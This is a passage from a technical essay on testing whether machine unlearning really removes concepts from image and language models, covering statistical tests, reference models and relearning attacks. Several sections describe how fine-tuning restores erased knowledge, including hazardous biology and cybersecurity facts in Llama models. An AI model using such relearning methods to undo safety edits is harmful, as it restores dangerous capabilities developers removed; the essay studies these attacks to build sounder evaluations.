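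Pham, Marshall and colleagues ran an early version of this control in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023). They had used fitted words to restore ten kinds of object in models edited with seven methods. This raised average recognition from 0–29% to 40–80%, compared with 78% for the unedited model. To check that the words weren't supplying the objects, they trained two small models on handwritten digits, leaving one digit out of the second model's training data. A fitted word worked significantly worse for the digit that the second model had never seen. They got a similar result in Stable Diffusion 1.4 when they compared concepts well represented in its training data with concepts that were probably absent.

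There is also a control for Van Gogh's style. Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-In Art*, trained an image model on about 9 million photographs, after filtering out paintings, drawings and other art. It has the same basic design as Stable Diffusion 1.4 and took 11,432 GPU-hours to train, compared with 150,000. When they fitted a word to Van Gogh's paintings, Stable Diffusion produced his style and the photograph model did not. The word therefore doesn't contain enough of the style to impose it on any model, which supports the usual reading of AdvUnlearn's result, that the style was still in the model. (The photograph model did learn painters' styles from a few examples when the researchers trained a small set of added weights, so further training needs a control of its own.)

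However, this model was trained on almost no paintings. A model trained on every painter except Van Gogh might come closer to his style, because a fitted word could combine thick brushstrokes from one artist with colors from another. That model would be the right control for a developer who removes only his style, but Ren and colleagues didn't train one. Their model was also trained on far fewer images than Stable Diffusion and uses a different text encoder, either of which could make it harder to fit a word.

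Retraining can take too many resources, as *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports for large language models. A tester can then approximate the control by running the probe on something the original model never learned, such as an invented object or person. If the probe works as well on that as on the removed concept, its success is little evidence of whether the edit worked.

The real control requires little computation on TOFU, because the retain-only model takes only a short time to train on the other authors, and testers already need it to calculate forget quality. Gupta and colleagues compare their leak rates only with those of the model before unlearning. If they put the same reworded questions to a retain-only model, it would probably also output Kuwait City as Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace, but nothing in its training would lead it to attribute the Prix Goncourt to him.

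## What a finite sample can show about zero

Premise 5 is that the data support a true zero. Testers have only a finite number of outputs, and models that differ may give the same results in a small sample. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size. If the power is low, the test will probably find no difference whether or not there is one.

### A p-value of 0.999

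In Gupta and colleagues' tests with 40 questions about invented authors, SimNPO had a forget quality of 0.999. Forget quality is the p-value from a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, and its calculation assumes that the truth ratios of the edited model and the retain-only model have the same distribution, so it is not the probability that the two models agree.

Let D be the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and n the number of questions per model. With equal numbers of questions, the formula in *Towards Evaluation for Real-World LLM Unlearning* (2025) becomes

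p ≈ 2 [exp(−nD²) − exp(−4nD²) + exp(−9nD²) − …].

For small p-values only the first term matters, and *Temper-Then-Tilt* uses only that term. Setting 2 exp(−nD²) equal to 0.05 gives the largest gap that passes at the 5% level, D = √(3.69/n). This is about 0.30 for 40 questions and 0.10 for 400.

A model with a gap of 0.30 can still contain many of the answers it was meant to lose. Suppose 12 of the 40 answers remain, so that the model's truth ratios for those questions are lower than any of the retain-only model's, and its truth ratios for the other 28 match the retain-only model's exactly. The gap is 12/40 = 0.30 and the p-value is about 0.054, so the model passes. With 400 questions, it could pass with 38 answers remaining.

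*DP2Unlearning* (2025) takes any p-value of at least 0.05 as a sign of good forgetting. It justifies this threshold by the 4,000 examples in TOFU, but forget quality uses only the forget questions, and TOFU's largest forget set has 400 of them.

Working backward from Gupta and colleagues' p-values gives the gaps behind them, shown here in brackets.

| Method | 40 questions | 200 questions | 400 questions |
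|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.999 (0.075) | 0.924 (0.055) | 0.984 (0.033) |
| ICUL | 0.405 (0.20) | 0.088 (0.125) | 0.006 (0.12) |
| SPUL | 0.266 (0.225) | 0.006 (0.17) | 0.001 (0.14) |

As the forget set grows, the gaps get smaller for ICUL and SPUL, the two methods that only change the prompt. The p-values still fall, because a test with more questions can detect smaller gaps. The gaps therefore don't support Gupta and colleagues' conclusion that these methods get worse with larger forget sets.

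SimNPO's p-value of 0.999 is also suspiciously high. Two independent samples of 40 truth ratios from the same distribution would have a gap of 0.075 or less only about 1% of the time. The p-value is probably this high because both models answer the same questions, and a question with a high ratio under one model tends to have a high ratio under the other. The test assumes independent samples, so its p-values are too high here and its power is lower than the formula suggests. Maini and colleagues considered a paired t-test but rejected it because it compares only means. A tester could instead randomly swap the two models' ratios for each question, repeat this many times, and see how large a Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap arises by chance, which would keep the pairing without comparing only means.

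*CLEAR* (2024), a benchmark that pairs invented authors with pictures, replaces the p-value with the Jensen–Shannon distance because the p-value sometimes fails to reflect differences in the data. The distance measures the size of the difference, but a tester still needs a confidence limit to know how far the estimate might be from the true value.

### A concept that never appears

The calculation is simpler when the concept measure is a yes or no. If a model's outputs show the concept at a rate π, the probability that none of n independent outputs shows it is (1 − π)ⁿ. This is about 5% for 3,000 outputs and a rate of 0.1%, so a tester who finds no instances in 3,000 outputs can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. This upper limit is roughly 3/n, so lowering it to 0.01% takes 30,000 outputs, and no finite sample can reduce it to zero.

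Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, apply limits of this kind to language models. They object that testers usually generate only one answer per question, always choosing the most probable next token. Such a test can easily miss an answer the model gives 10% of the time. They examined a version of Llama 2 edited to forget Harry Potter. The model appeared to have forgotten the books when tested this way, but random sampling produced correct answers, and for 38% of the questions the upper limit on the leakage rate was above 10%. They counted any answer containing a keyword as a leak and had no model that had never seen the books for comparison, so some of the leaks may have been guesses.

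The 0.1% limit assumes that the 3,000 outputs are independent, each from a new prompt. If a tester instead generates 30 outputs for each of 100 prompts, the limit for any single prompt is about 10%. If each prompt either always or never produces the concept, the repeated outputs add no information, and up to 3% of similar prompts could still produce it.

Scholten and colleagues also give a limit for concepts that come in degrees, equal to the share of outputs scoring above a chosen threshold plus √(ln(1/α)/(2n)), where 1 − α is the confidence level. With 3,000 outputs and 95% confidence, the added term is 2.2 percentage points. This is much larger than 0.1 percentage points because the limit holds for every threshold at once. A tester who fixes one threshold in advance can record only whether each output scores above it and use the tighter limit.

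### Making the difference the hypothesis to reject

An ordinary test starts from the hypothesis that the two distributions are identical, so a tester with little data is likely to report success. Liu and Gandy (2026) also point out in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* that two real distributions are almost never exactly equal, so with enough data an ordinary test will eventually reject equality, however unimportant the difference.

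Equivalence testing reverses the usual hypotheses, so the tester chooses a margin θ and tries to reject the hypothesis that the difference is at least θ. Drug researchers developed it to check whether a cheaper drug works about as well as an existing one. If two models do differ by at least θ, a test at the 5% level will wrongly declare them equivalent at most about 5% of the time. Too little data leads to no conclusion instead of a pass.

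Suppose an edited model and a reference each show a style in 20 of 1,000 outputs, and the margin is 2 percentage points. The simplest equivalence test combines two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the edited model's rate is at least 2 points higher than the reference's and one to rule out that it is at least 2 points lower. The standard error of the difference is about 0.63 points, so the data rule out differences of more than about 1 point in either direction, and the models pass. With 2 instances in 100 outputs from each model, the data rule out only differences of more than about 3.3 points, so the models fail. An ordinary test finds no significant difference in either case. If it is harmless for the edited model to imitate the style less often than the reference does, as with most styles, the developer needs only the test that rules out a higher rate.

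If a concept never appears in 3,000 outputs from either model, a developer can replace the claim of zero with the claim that, on prompts like these, the edited model shows the concept less than 0.1 percentage points more often than the reference, with 95% confidence. The developer can't set a similar limit on KL(model‖reference) if the reference never shows the concept, because the divergence would be infinite even if the edited model showed it only once in a billion outputs.

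SimNPO's result looks much weaker when stated this way. If the 40 questions are a random sample from a larger body of facts, each model's measured cumulative distribution is within 0.23 of its true one with 97.5% confidence. The true gap could then be as large as 0.075 + 0.23 + 0.23, or about 0.54. With 400 questions the limit is about 0.18. SimNPO's p-value was slightly lower with 400 questions, but the evidence of a close match was much stronger. If the developer cares only about the original 40 questions, there is no sampling error, and since the truth ratios involve no random choices, the gap of 0.075 is a real difference between the two models.

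Liu and Gandy extend equivalence testing to whole distributions, measuring the difference between them with maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). One of their tests approximates the random error with a normal distribution. This approximation is poor when the margin is small, and the test can then find equivalence too often. The other test estimates the random error by resampling the data, and finds equivalence only if the measured MMD plus an allowance for that error is below the margin. This second test controls false findings of equivalence better but has less power.

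They also suggest a way to choose the margin from the data, as the smallest one that the test can establish with a given power. Such a margin depends on the sample size, not on how much harm a remaining difference could do. An artist would probably find "fewer than one imitation in 1,000 images" easier to judge than any value of MMD.

### Kernel tests against a retrained model

*Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* offers a way to test for differences without assuming a particular shape for the distributions. Its main test for unlearning uses the hockey-stick divergence,

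HS(P‖Q) = max [P(A) − exp(ε)Q(A)], over all events A.

At ε = 0 this is total variation. In general it is zero when no event is more than exp(ε) times as probable under P as under Q. If this holds in both directions, the edit meets the standard definition of unlearning with tolerance ε and δ = 0. The test has four steps:

1. Divide the samples from each distribution into two parts.
2. Use the first part to estimate the ratio of the two probability densities, r(x) = P(x)/Q(x), with a kernel method. A regularization parameter keeps the estimate from following random noise too closely.
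3. In the second part, find the share of samples from P for which r(x) is at least exp(ε), and subtract exp(ε) times the same share for Q.
4. Shuffle the samples between the two groups many times and recalculate the statistic. The test rejects equality at the 5% level if the real value is larger than about 95% of the shuffled ones.

The same method works for other divergences if the formula in the third step changes. The test also combines results for several kernel widths and regularization strengths, since no single setting detects every kind of difference.

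The unlearning experiment used small image classifiers, not generative models, and compared distributions over trained models. The forget set was ten random pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. For each procedure, the researchers produced 5,000 models and divided them into ten groups of 500 to repeat each test ten times. They compared full retraining with four simple edits and with two controls that had never seen the ten pictures. The last column gives the results of a different test, described below.

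| Procedure | Differences found at ε = 0 | Differences found at ε = 0.1 | Closer to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training on the retain set | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Pruning neurons active on the forget set | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Dampening weights important for the forget set | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Training on random labels, then on the retain set | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
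| Control: retraining for half as long | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Control: retraining with a larger batch size | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

At ε = 0, every edit differed from retraining, but so did both controls. A tolerance of 0.1 didn't solve this problem, because the test still rejected the control with half the training every time but rejected pruning and dampening only once each. Some rejections at 0.1 may be false alarms, because shuffling simulates two identical distributions rather than two that differ within the tolerance.

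In the same experiment, power varied greatly between tests on the same models. A test called KALE, based on a regularized form of KL divergence, never detected a difference for pruning, dampening or random labels at ε = 0, although the hockey-stick test and two versions of MMD detected it every time. A tester using only KALE could have reported that these three edits were indistinguishable from retraining.

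A better hypothesis might be that the edited model matches some model retrained without the forget set, whatever the training procedure. The paper mentions this option but describes a practical test for it as an open problem.

### Adding the original model to the comparison

The paper's own solution is a test with three distributions: the original model O, the unlearned model U and the retrained model R. The hypothesis that unlearning worked is

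MMD(U, R) ≤ MMD(U, O).

The test rejects this if the unlearned model is significantly closer to the original than to the retrained model. The last column of the table shows that both controls passed every time, and that random labels was the only edit that also passed every time. The paper warns against using these results to rank the methods, because its versions of them were deliberately simple.

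This test avoids rejecting a model merely because of its batch size, but it is much weaker than requiring zero divergence. Suppose the original model produces Van Goghs in 76% of its images, the retrained model in none and the edited model in 30%. The edited model passes because its rate is closer to the retrained model's (30 points away) than to the original's (46 points away). A badly damaged model that is far from both could also pass if it is slightly closer to the retrained one.

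The three-model test also assumes that the removal succeeded unless the data show otherwise, so a small sample favors the developer. A stricter version would require evidence that the edited model is closer to the retrained model than to the original. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, removing ten pictures from tens of thousands can hardly change a classifier, so the test may have responded mostly to other effects of the edits, such as extra training.

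### Other sources of error

Generating more outputs doesn't reduce the error that comes from using a single retrained model. For a question about the profession of the invented author's father, Cho and colleagues' three retain-only models gave "a professional videographer" probabilities of about 30%, 6% and 0.2%. An edited model that matches one of them well could match another badly.

Seed baselines like the one for FADE help, but they need many models to support a significance test. If an edited model is no different from k retrained ones, it has a 1/(k + 1) chance of being the furthest from the rest. With three retrained models, the lowest possible p-value is 25%, and a p-value of 5% would require at least 19 retrained models. Maini and colleagues mention a 2023 competition whose guidelines called for more than 500 copies of the model, which they consider infeasible for large language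 models.

Estimated divergences are also biased, especially when outputs have many dimensions. Random differences between samples make a simple estimate too high. If two identical distributions have K possible values and a tester draws a large number n of outputs from each, the estimated KL divergence averages about (K − 1)/n. With 1,000 outputs from each, that is about 0.001 nats for a yes-or-no concept measure and 0.1 nats for 100 categories. Complete images have far more possible values than any sample could cover, so the tester has to smooth, or regularize, the estimate. Strong regularization pulls the estimated density ratio toward 1 and can make the estimated divergence too low. In *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, the error bound for the density-ratio estimate shrinks at best with the sixth root of the sample size, so halving the bound takes at least 64 times as many samples.

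A general comparison can also have little power against a rare concept. One of the paper's benchmarks, from particle physics, adds a narrow bump to a smooth distribution. In one version, the bump contains about 0.35% of the total probability. With 5,000 samples from each distribution, the MMD test detected the bump in 3% of trials, barely above its false-alarm rate of 2.3%, and KALE detected it in 33%. Someone who knew where to look would expect about 20 samples around the bump in one set and 4 in the other, a clear difference. With a good concept measure, the tester has the same advantage of knowing where to look.

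For diffusion models, FADE also has an error because it uses bounds in place of exact log-probabilities. If the edited model's bound is looser than the reference's by the same amount for every image, the error raises one of FADE's two averages and lowers the other, so it can't make the score too low. But if the edited model's bound is especially loose for its own images, the score can be too low, and generating more images won't correct it.

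Even with exact probabilities, a FADE score close to the seed baseline wouldn't rule out a large difference in the concept. Cho and colleagues' baseline for Van Gogh's style was 1.92. If the reference shows the style in 2% of its images and the edited model shows it in 50%, the Jeffreys divergence between their concept values is about 1.87, which is below that baseline.

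## Why matching outputs does not prevent relearning

Premise 6 is that a model's outputs represent the model itself. Developers who publish their weights need this premise because anyone can then train the model further and may bring the concept back. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this premise under nearly ideal conditions in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They had a retain-only model and could train an edited model to copy its outputs directly.

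### Two students with the same outputs

Lee and colleagues chose the Korean language as the concept to remove. They trained an original model with about 100 million parameters on 1 billion tokens of English and 1 billion of Korean, and a retain-only model of the same design on English alone. They then trained two "students" to copy the retain-only model's next-token probabilities on both English and Korean text, with KL(reference‖model) as the loss. The edited student started with the original model's weights, and the fresh student with random weights. The divergence approached zero for both.

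Next, they trained both students and the retain-only model on Korean for up to 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens, which is less than 1% of the Korean text that the original model had seen. They tried ten learning rates and took the best result at each point, as a determined attacker would. The edited student learned Korean quickly, while the fresh student took about as long as the retain-only model.

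The result was the same for arithmetic. The original model had about 300 million parameters and had learned all four basic operations, while the retain-only model was trained only on addition and subtraction. After both students had learned to copy the retain-only model, the edited student learned multiplication and division much faster than the fresh one.

A tester who compared only outputs would get a divergence near zero for both students. But the weights claim is false for the edited student, which had learned Korean, because the training removed the language from its outputs but not from its weights. The claim is approximately true for the fresh student, which had never learned Korean and so had none left over in its weights. What a near-zero divergence implies about relearning therefore depends on where the weights came from.

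The match was very close but not exact. Outputs that a student produces rarely and the retain-only model never produces barely increase KL(reference‖model), so a trace of Korean in the edited student's outputs might explain part of its head start. But even an exact match wouldn't have ruled out a head start, as a much smaller model shows.

### Equal outputs from unequal weights

Suppose a model has only two weights, a and b, and its output for an input x is abx. Here a represents how strongly the network detects a pattern, and b represents how strongly it uses the pattern in its output. In an edited model, a is 1 and b is 0, while in a model that never learned the pattern, a is 0.1 and b is 0. Both models output zero for every input, so every divergence between them is zero.

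Now we train both to output 1 when x is 1, using gradient descent on the loss ½(ab − 1)² with a step size of 0.1. Each step changes the weights by

a → a + 0.1(1 − ab)b and b → b + 0.1(1 − ab)a.

After one training step, the edited model's output is 0.1 and the other model's is 0.001. The edited model takes 6 steps to get halfway to the target, and the other model takes 31. The edit had set b to zero but left the detector in place, so training only had to reconnect it. Lee and colleagues' edited student may similarly have kept its internal machinery for Korean but stopped using it.

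Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that no test of a model's outputs, even with unlimited queries, can certify how the model will behave after one more training step.

### A guarantee that survives further training

A guarantee about relearning has to concern the weights. The standard one is (ε, δ)-unlearning, the definition with two tolerances from the start of this discussion, which Triantafillou and colleagues credit to a 2021 paper by Neel and colleagues. Let θ_U be the weights that the edit produces and θ_R the weights that retraining without the unwanted data produces. In symbols, for every set S of possible weights,

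Pr[θ_U ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) Pr[θ_R ∈ S] + δ,

and the same inequality holds with θ_U and θ_R swapped.

This guarantee survives any later training. Suppose someone trains the model further with a procedure g that uses random choices r, such as the order of the examples, and let B be an outcome such as "the model relearns Korean within 100 steps". For any fixed r, the weights that lead to this outcome form a set, S_r, so both inequalities hold for S_r. Averaging over r gives

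Pr[g(θ_U, r) ∈ B] ≤ exp(ε) Pr[g(θ_R, r) ∈ B] + δ,

and the same with the two models swapped. If both tolerances are zero, the edited and retrained models are equally likely to relearn Korean in any given number of steps. If ε is 0.1, δ is 0.01 and a retrained model has a 2% chance of relearning it within 100 steps, the edited model's chance is at most 3.2%. The proof also covers an attacker who inspects the weights before choosing how to train, because that choice is part of g.

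The data-processing inequality applies to further training as well as to generating outputs. If two models' weights have the same distribution, they will still have the same distribution after the same further training. This is not guaranteed when only the outputs match, because gradient descent uses the weights themselves, including any differences that don't affect the outputs.

A developer can't establish (ε, δ)-unlearning by testing one edited model, because the definition compares the distribution of models that editing could produce with the distribution that retraining could produce. Without a proof about the editing method, developers usually look for evidence of removal by training the edited model on the concept and measuring how quickly the model relearns it.

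### When training teaches the concept again

Training on a concept also teaches it, so quick relearning alone doesn't prove that the edit left something behind. But in Lee and colleagues' experiment, all three models trained on the same Korean text, so the text can't explain why the edited student learned faster than the retain-only model.

The same control changes the results for image classifiers. In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026) tried to restore a forgotten class without real images. They generated random vectors as inputs for the classifier's final layer. They labeled the vectors classified with the lowest confidence as the forgotten class, kept the classifier's own labels for those with the highest confidence, and retrained only the final layer. If the classifier then recognizes real images of the forgotten class, it can't have learned what those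 images look like from the random vectors.

Several edited classifiers recovered the class in this way, but only some recovered it better than a classifier retrained without that class. Features learned from other classes can apparently be enough to separate a class the network has never seen. Without the retrained classifier for comparison, Dehghani and colleagues would have had to count every recovery as a failed removal.

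### Facts that the attacker never sees

Retraining a large language model for this comparison usually costs too much. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use held-out facts instead:

1. The developer removes a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of major events in the twentieth century.
2. The attacker trains the edited model on about 80% of them (628 questions in their experiments).
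3. The tester asks about the other 20% (157 questions).

The model can't learn the held-out answers from the attacker's training, because knowing when one event happened doesn't reveal when an unrelated one did. If the model gets those answers right more often than chance, they must have come from its weights.

Deeb and Roger's definition of removal explains why matching outputs does not prevent relearning. Let Y be the answer to a question, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. They count the fact as removed only if the mutual information between Y and the edited weights is zero, meaning the weights would have been the same, apart from random variation, if the answer had been 1949. Training on unrelated facts can't create information about Y, so after complete removal, a model trained this way would still answer no better than chance.

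They applied three edits to Llama 3 8B: RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on material to keep, and training on wrong answers. They considered only versions whose accuracy on other material fell by no more than 5%. For facts learned in the model's main training, the edited models' accuracy on the held-out questions returned to at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same further training.

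This figure somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because it includes correct guesses. If the original model gets 60% of four-option questions right, a model with no knowledge would have a recovery rate of 42%, because it would get 25% right by guessing. At a recovery rate of 88%, the edited model gets about 53% right and keeps 79% of the original's advantage over guessing, so most of the knowledge was still there.

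Their results also suggest that edits remove facts more thoroughly if the model learned them in a separate, later round of training. In TOFU, the model learns about the invented authors this way, so an edit may look more robust on TOFU than it would on facts from a model's main training.

### When held-out questions are not independent

The method fails if training on some questions helps the model answer the held-out ones. Feng, Xu and colleagues found this problem in a multiple-choice version of TOFU. They used Phi-1.5, a language model released before TOFU existed, so its training data can't have included facts about TOFU's fictional authors. Training it on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions significantly raised its accuracy on held-out questions about other people. The model may have learned how to handle the format, or learned some regular difference between right and wrong options. A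 tester who saw the same improvement in an edited model could easily mistake it for the return of forgotten facts.

Deeb and Roger require that, in a valid test, the same training must not help a model that never learned any of the facts. Feng, Xu and colleagues' experiment directly checks that condition, and this version of TOFU fails it. Deeb and Roger ran their own check on randomly generated names and birth years, where they could be confident that no fact revealed another.

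The format of the answers can also change the conclusion. Feng, Xu and colleagues trained edited models on material related to a biology test and scored them in two ways. Accuracy returned to about its original level when they took the most probable option letter as the model's answer, but often did not when they compared the probabilities of the written answers, particularly in models edited with NPO.

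Relearning is stronger evidence when the training adds very little information. Feng, Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which an RMU edit reduced a model's accuracy on the biology test to 29.9%. Training on five examples from the retain set raised it to 62.4%, close to the 64.4% before the edit. The test has nearly 1,300 questions, so the model answered about 400 more correctly. Five examples can't have supplied those answers, although they may have restored the model's ability to choose a letter.

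This control is harder to apply to an artist's style, because a style has no independent parts to hold out. Half of Van Gogh's paintings would teach a model a good deal about the other half. A tester could train the edited model on other painters and check whether Van Gogh's style returns, as Suriyakumar and colleagues brought back erased celebrities by training on pictures of other people. But the tester would still need to know how much of Van Gogh's style a model could assemble from those painters alone, and measuring that requires a model that never saw his work.

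### What slow relearning shows

Slow relearning can be misleading too. If an edit badly damages a model, the model may fail to relearn the concept because it can no longer learn much of anything in the available time.

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, tried to distinguish these cases by measuring how an edit changes the weights' sensitivity to a subject. For each weight θ_i, they calculate

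F_i = average over texts about the subject of (∂L/∂θ_i)²,

where L is the model's loss on a text. F_i is large if a small change in that weight would greatly affect the loss. They compare the values before and after the edit, F and F′, and report the relative shift ‖F − F′‖/‖F‖. They calculate this shift for the material to forget, for related material to keep and for general text.

They then trained 11 edited versions of Llama 3.1 8B to relearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, and measured how much accuracy on that material recovered. Models with larger internal shifts on the forget material tended to recover more accuracy (rank correlation 0.65, p = 0.030), so a larger shift did not indicate more thorough removal.

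| Edited models | Shift, forget material | Shift, general text | Accuracy recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATU, RSV, Obliviate | under 0.1% | under 1% | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 6.1–7.6% | 0.2–2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| Gradient ascent, GD, LoKU+FILA | 2.8–14.2% | 11.4–15.3% | 0 to 1.2 points |

Much of the correlation may arise simply because the shift separates edits that had an effect from edits that didn't. The three edits in the table's top row had hardly changed the model or its accuracy, so there was almost nothing to recover. The five in the middle row had suppressed some of the knowledge, and further training restored part of it. The differences within the middle row are too small, and the models too few, to show whether the shift predicts recovery among edits that worked.

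The shift on general text is probably more useful. The three models in the bottom row recovered almost nothing, so a test of relearning alone would have ranked them as very robust. But they also shifted a lot on general text and lost much of their general accuracy, which indicates that they had collapsed. Ataee and Triantafillou don't claim that a large shift proves removal, and they had no retain-only model to compare relearning against.

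Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, score the relearning process directly. They add up the model's excess loss on the forget set over K steps of relearning,

delay = Σ [L(θ_t) − L*], for t = 0 to K,

where θ_t is the model after t steps and L* is the lowest loss that training can reach. They regard a longer delay as better removal, and they design an edit to maximize it. At each step, the edit shrinks the weights slightly, adds random noise, lowers the loss on the retain set and raises it on the forget set. They report that it resists relearning in both classification and image generation.

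This score depends on how high the loss starts as well as how fast it falls. Suppose an edited model's excess loss is 10 at first, 1 after one step and 0 after two, while a retain-only model's is 2, 1.5, 1, 0.5 and 0. The edited model relearns the material in half as many steps, but its delay is 11 and the retain-only model's is 5. Edits do produce very high starting losses. One of Lee and colleagues' edits, which combined gradient ascent on Korean with ordinary training on English, raised the loss on Korean from about 3.5 to more than 30, and the model still relearned Korean quickly. Comparing how many steps each model needs to reach the same loss would avoid this problem.

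### Edits designed to resist relearning

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation for why most edits are so easy to reverse. A network's activations vary a great deal in a few directions, which many different texts share, and only slightly in the others. Xiao and colleagues found that edits mostly change the activations in the high-variance directions, and that relearning reverses these changes first. In a simplified linear model of training, the share of a change that relearning has reversed after t steps is about

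1 − exp(−cσ²t),

where σ² is the variance in that direction and c is a constant. If one direction has 100 times the variance of another, relearning will have reversed only about 2% of the change in the low-variance direction by the time it has reversed 90% of the change in the other.

Their method, MCU, therefore ignores the high-variance directions when it calculates the edit's loss, so the edit concentrates on the others. They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B with Deeb and Roger's held-out-facts method. The MLP Breaking edit pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original values, and CIR, an earlier technique, removes shared directions from the gradient. Each cell gives accuracy after the edit, then accuracy after relearning.

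| Model | Cybersecurity | Biology | Years of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, no edit | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| RMU | 28.7%, then 54.6% | 26.7%, then 49.8% | 33.0%, then 64.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3%, then 55.8% | 29.9%, then 58.8% | 27.0%, then 51.5% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2%, then 37.2% | 22.1%, then 29.7% | 32.7%, then 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9%, then 31.6% | 22.8%, then 26.4% | 25.9%, then 30.9% |

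These results are much better than those Deeb and Roger got in 2024. With both techniques, accuracy on biology after relearning was close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the model's score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 65.1% to 64.5%. RMU reduced that score to 45.5%, and most of the biology knowledge still returned. Most of the improvement over plain MLP Breaking came from CIR. On cybersecurity, adding MCU alone reduced accuracy after relearning only from 55.8% to 52.0%.

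It is less clear that the knowledge is gone. The formula describes a delay, so an attacker who trained 100 times as long would reverse 90% of the change in the low-variance direction too. Xiao and colleagues reply that the gradients in those directions tend to cancel out across examples, so even unlimited training might not reliably reverse the change. But Deeb and Roger warn that some edits make further training slower or harder without removing anything, and a method that chooses the directions in which training is slowest could be one of them. An attack that recovers held-out facts shows that they were still in the weights, but one that fails may have been too weak to recover them.

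### Distilling into damaged weights

Lee and colleagues instead use distillation, which trains one network to copy another's outputs. Developers already use it to make smaller, cheaper models. If a developer edits a model to suppress a concept and then distills it into a fresh student, a network with random weights, none of the original weights carry over. The student learns only from the edited model's outputs and the training text. If those outputs don't express the concept, that is a reason to expect that the student's weights don't encode it either.

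They tested this with three ordinary edits in place of a perfect retain-only teacher. In every case, the distilled model relearned the unwanted material more slowly than the edited model it had copied, and sometimes nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The distilled model's resistance to relearning still depended on the quality of the edit. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the teacher with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division. MaxEnt, an edit that makes a model's predictions for unwanted material as uncertain as possible, left 80% and 1.3%, and the model distilled from it resisted relearning better.

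Training a new network from random weights takes a lot of computation, so Lee and colleagues also tried starting from damaged weights. They call the method UNDO, for "Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs". If θ is the edited model's weights and N is random noise, the student starts with

(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where α controls how much of the old weights to discard and β controls the strength of the noise. The student then learns to copy the edited model until it reaches at least 95% of that model's performance on the material to keep, or has gone through the training data once. When α is 0, the student is just the edited model. When α and β are both 1, it starts from random weights.

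A larger α makes relearning slower, but the student then needs more training to recover its other abilities. In the language experiment, resistance rose roughly in proportion to the computation, and an α of 0.2 was enough for a noticeable effect. The arithmetic models needed an α of at least 0.55 for a meaningful improvement. At the strongest settings, models trained with UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, and they took 60–80% as much computation. UNDO also required labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires a developer to find all the unwanted material.

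The results were weaker for a larger model trained on realistic data. UNDO made Gemma 2 2B slower to relearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, but the model's general knowledge score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they distilled the model too briefly, since they used only 0.015% as much data as its original training did.

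Intermediate settings also lack the theoretical support that random weights provide. In the comparison with other methods on language and arithmetic, α was 0.6 and β was 0.1, so the student started with 0.4 times the old weights plus 0.06 times the noise. For Gemma, β was 0, so Lee and colleagues multiplied every weight by 0.75. Dividing by 0.75 would reverse this, so the step removes no information. Any removal has to happen during the distillation that follows, as the student adjusts its weights to regain its other abilities, and the method does not guarantee that these adjustments will overwrite what remains of the concept.

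## What internal measurements add

A tester who has a model's weights can measure its activations as well as its outputs, and activations sometimes differ between two models whose outputs match. In the two-weight model from the last section, both versions output 0 for an input of 1, but the value after the first weight is 1 in the edited version and 0.1 in the version that never learned the pattern.

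Larger networks are harder to compare because their neurons have no fixed order. If a developer swaps two neurons along with all their connections, the network still computes the same function, but its activations appear in different positions. The KL divergence between the original and reordered activations can be infinite, so testers need other ways to compare them. Matching activations at one layer also doesn't guarantee matching outputs, because the layers after it may differ.

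### Equal outputs from different activations

*Erased, but Not Gone* proves that an edited classifier can match a retrained one on every training image and still have different activations. The proof concerns the last layer, which multiplies the activations h(x) by a matrix W to get a score for each class. Suppose there is a nonzero vector z₀ for which Wz₀ = 0. Take the retrained model's activations and add z₀ to them, but only for images in the forget set. The scores for those images are then

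W(h(x) + z₀) = Wh(x) + Wz₀ = Wh(x),

so they don't change at all. Such a vector always exists if the last layer has more inputs than outputs. ResNet-18, the main classifier in the experiments, turns 512 activations into 10 scores.

The hidden difference can contain the concept. If the forget set is every picture of an airplane and z₀ is large, anyone who can read the activations can identify the airplane pictures, even though the scores exactly match those of a model that never learned the class.

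The experiments removed airplanes from classifiers trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10. The researchers also trained ten classifiers without any airplanes, plus another one as a control. To compare networks whose neurons don't line up, they used centered kernel alignment (CKA). For each network, this method calculates how similar the activations are for every pair of images. If K and L are the resulting tables for two networks,

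CKA = ⟨K, L⟩ / (‖K‖ ‖L‖),

where ⟨K, L⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖K‖ is the square root of ⟨K, K⟩. The score is 1 if the two tables are proportional.

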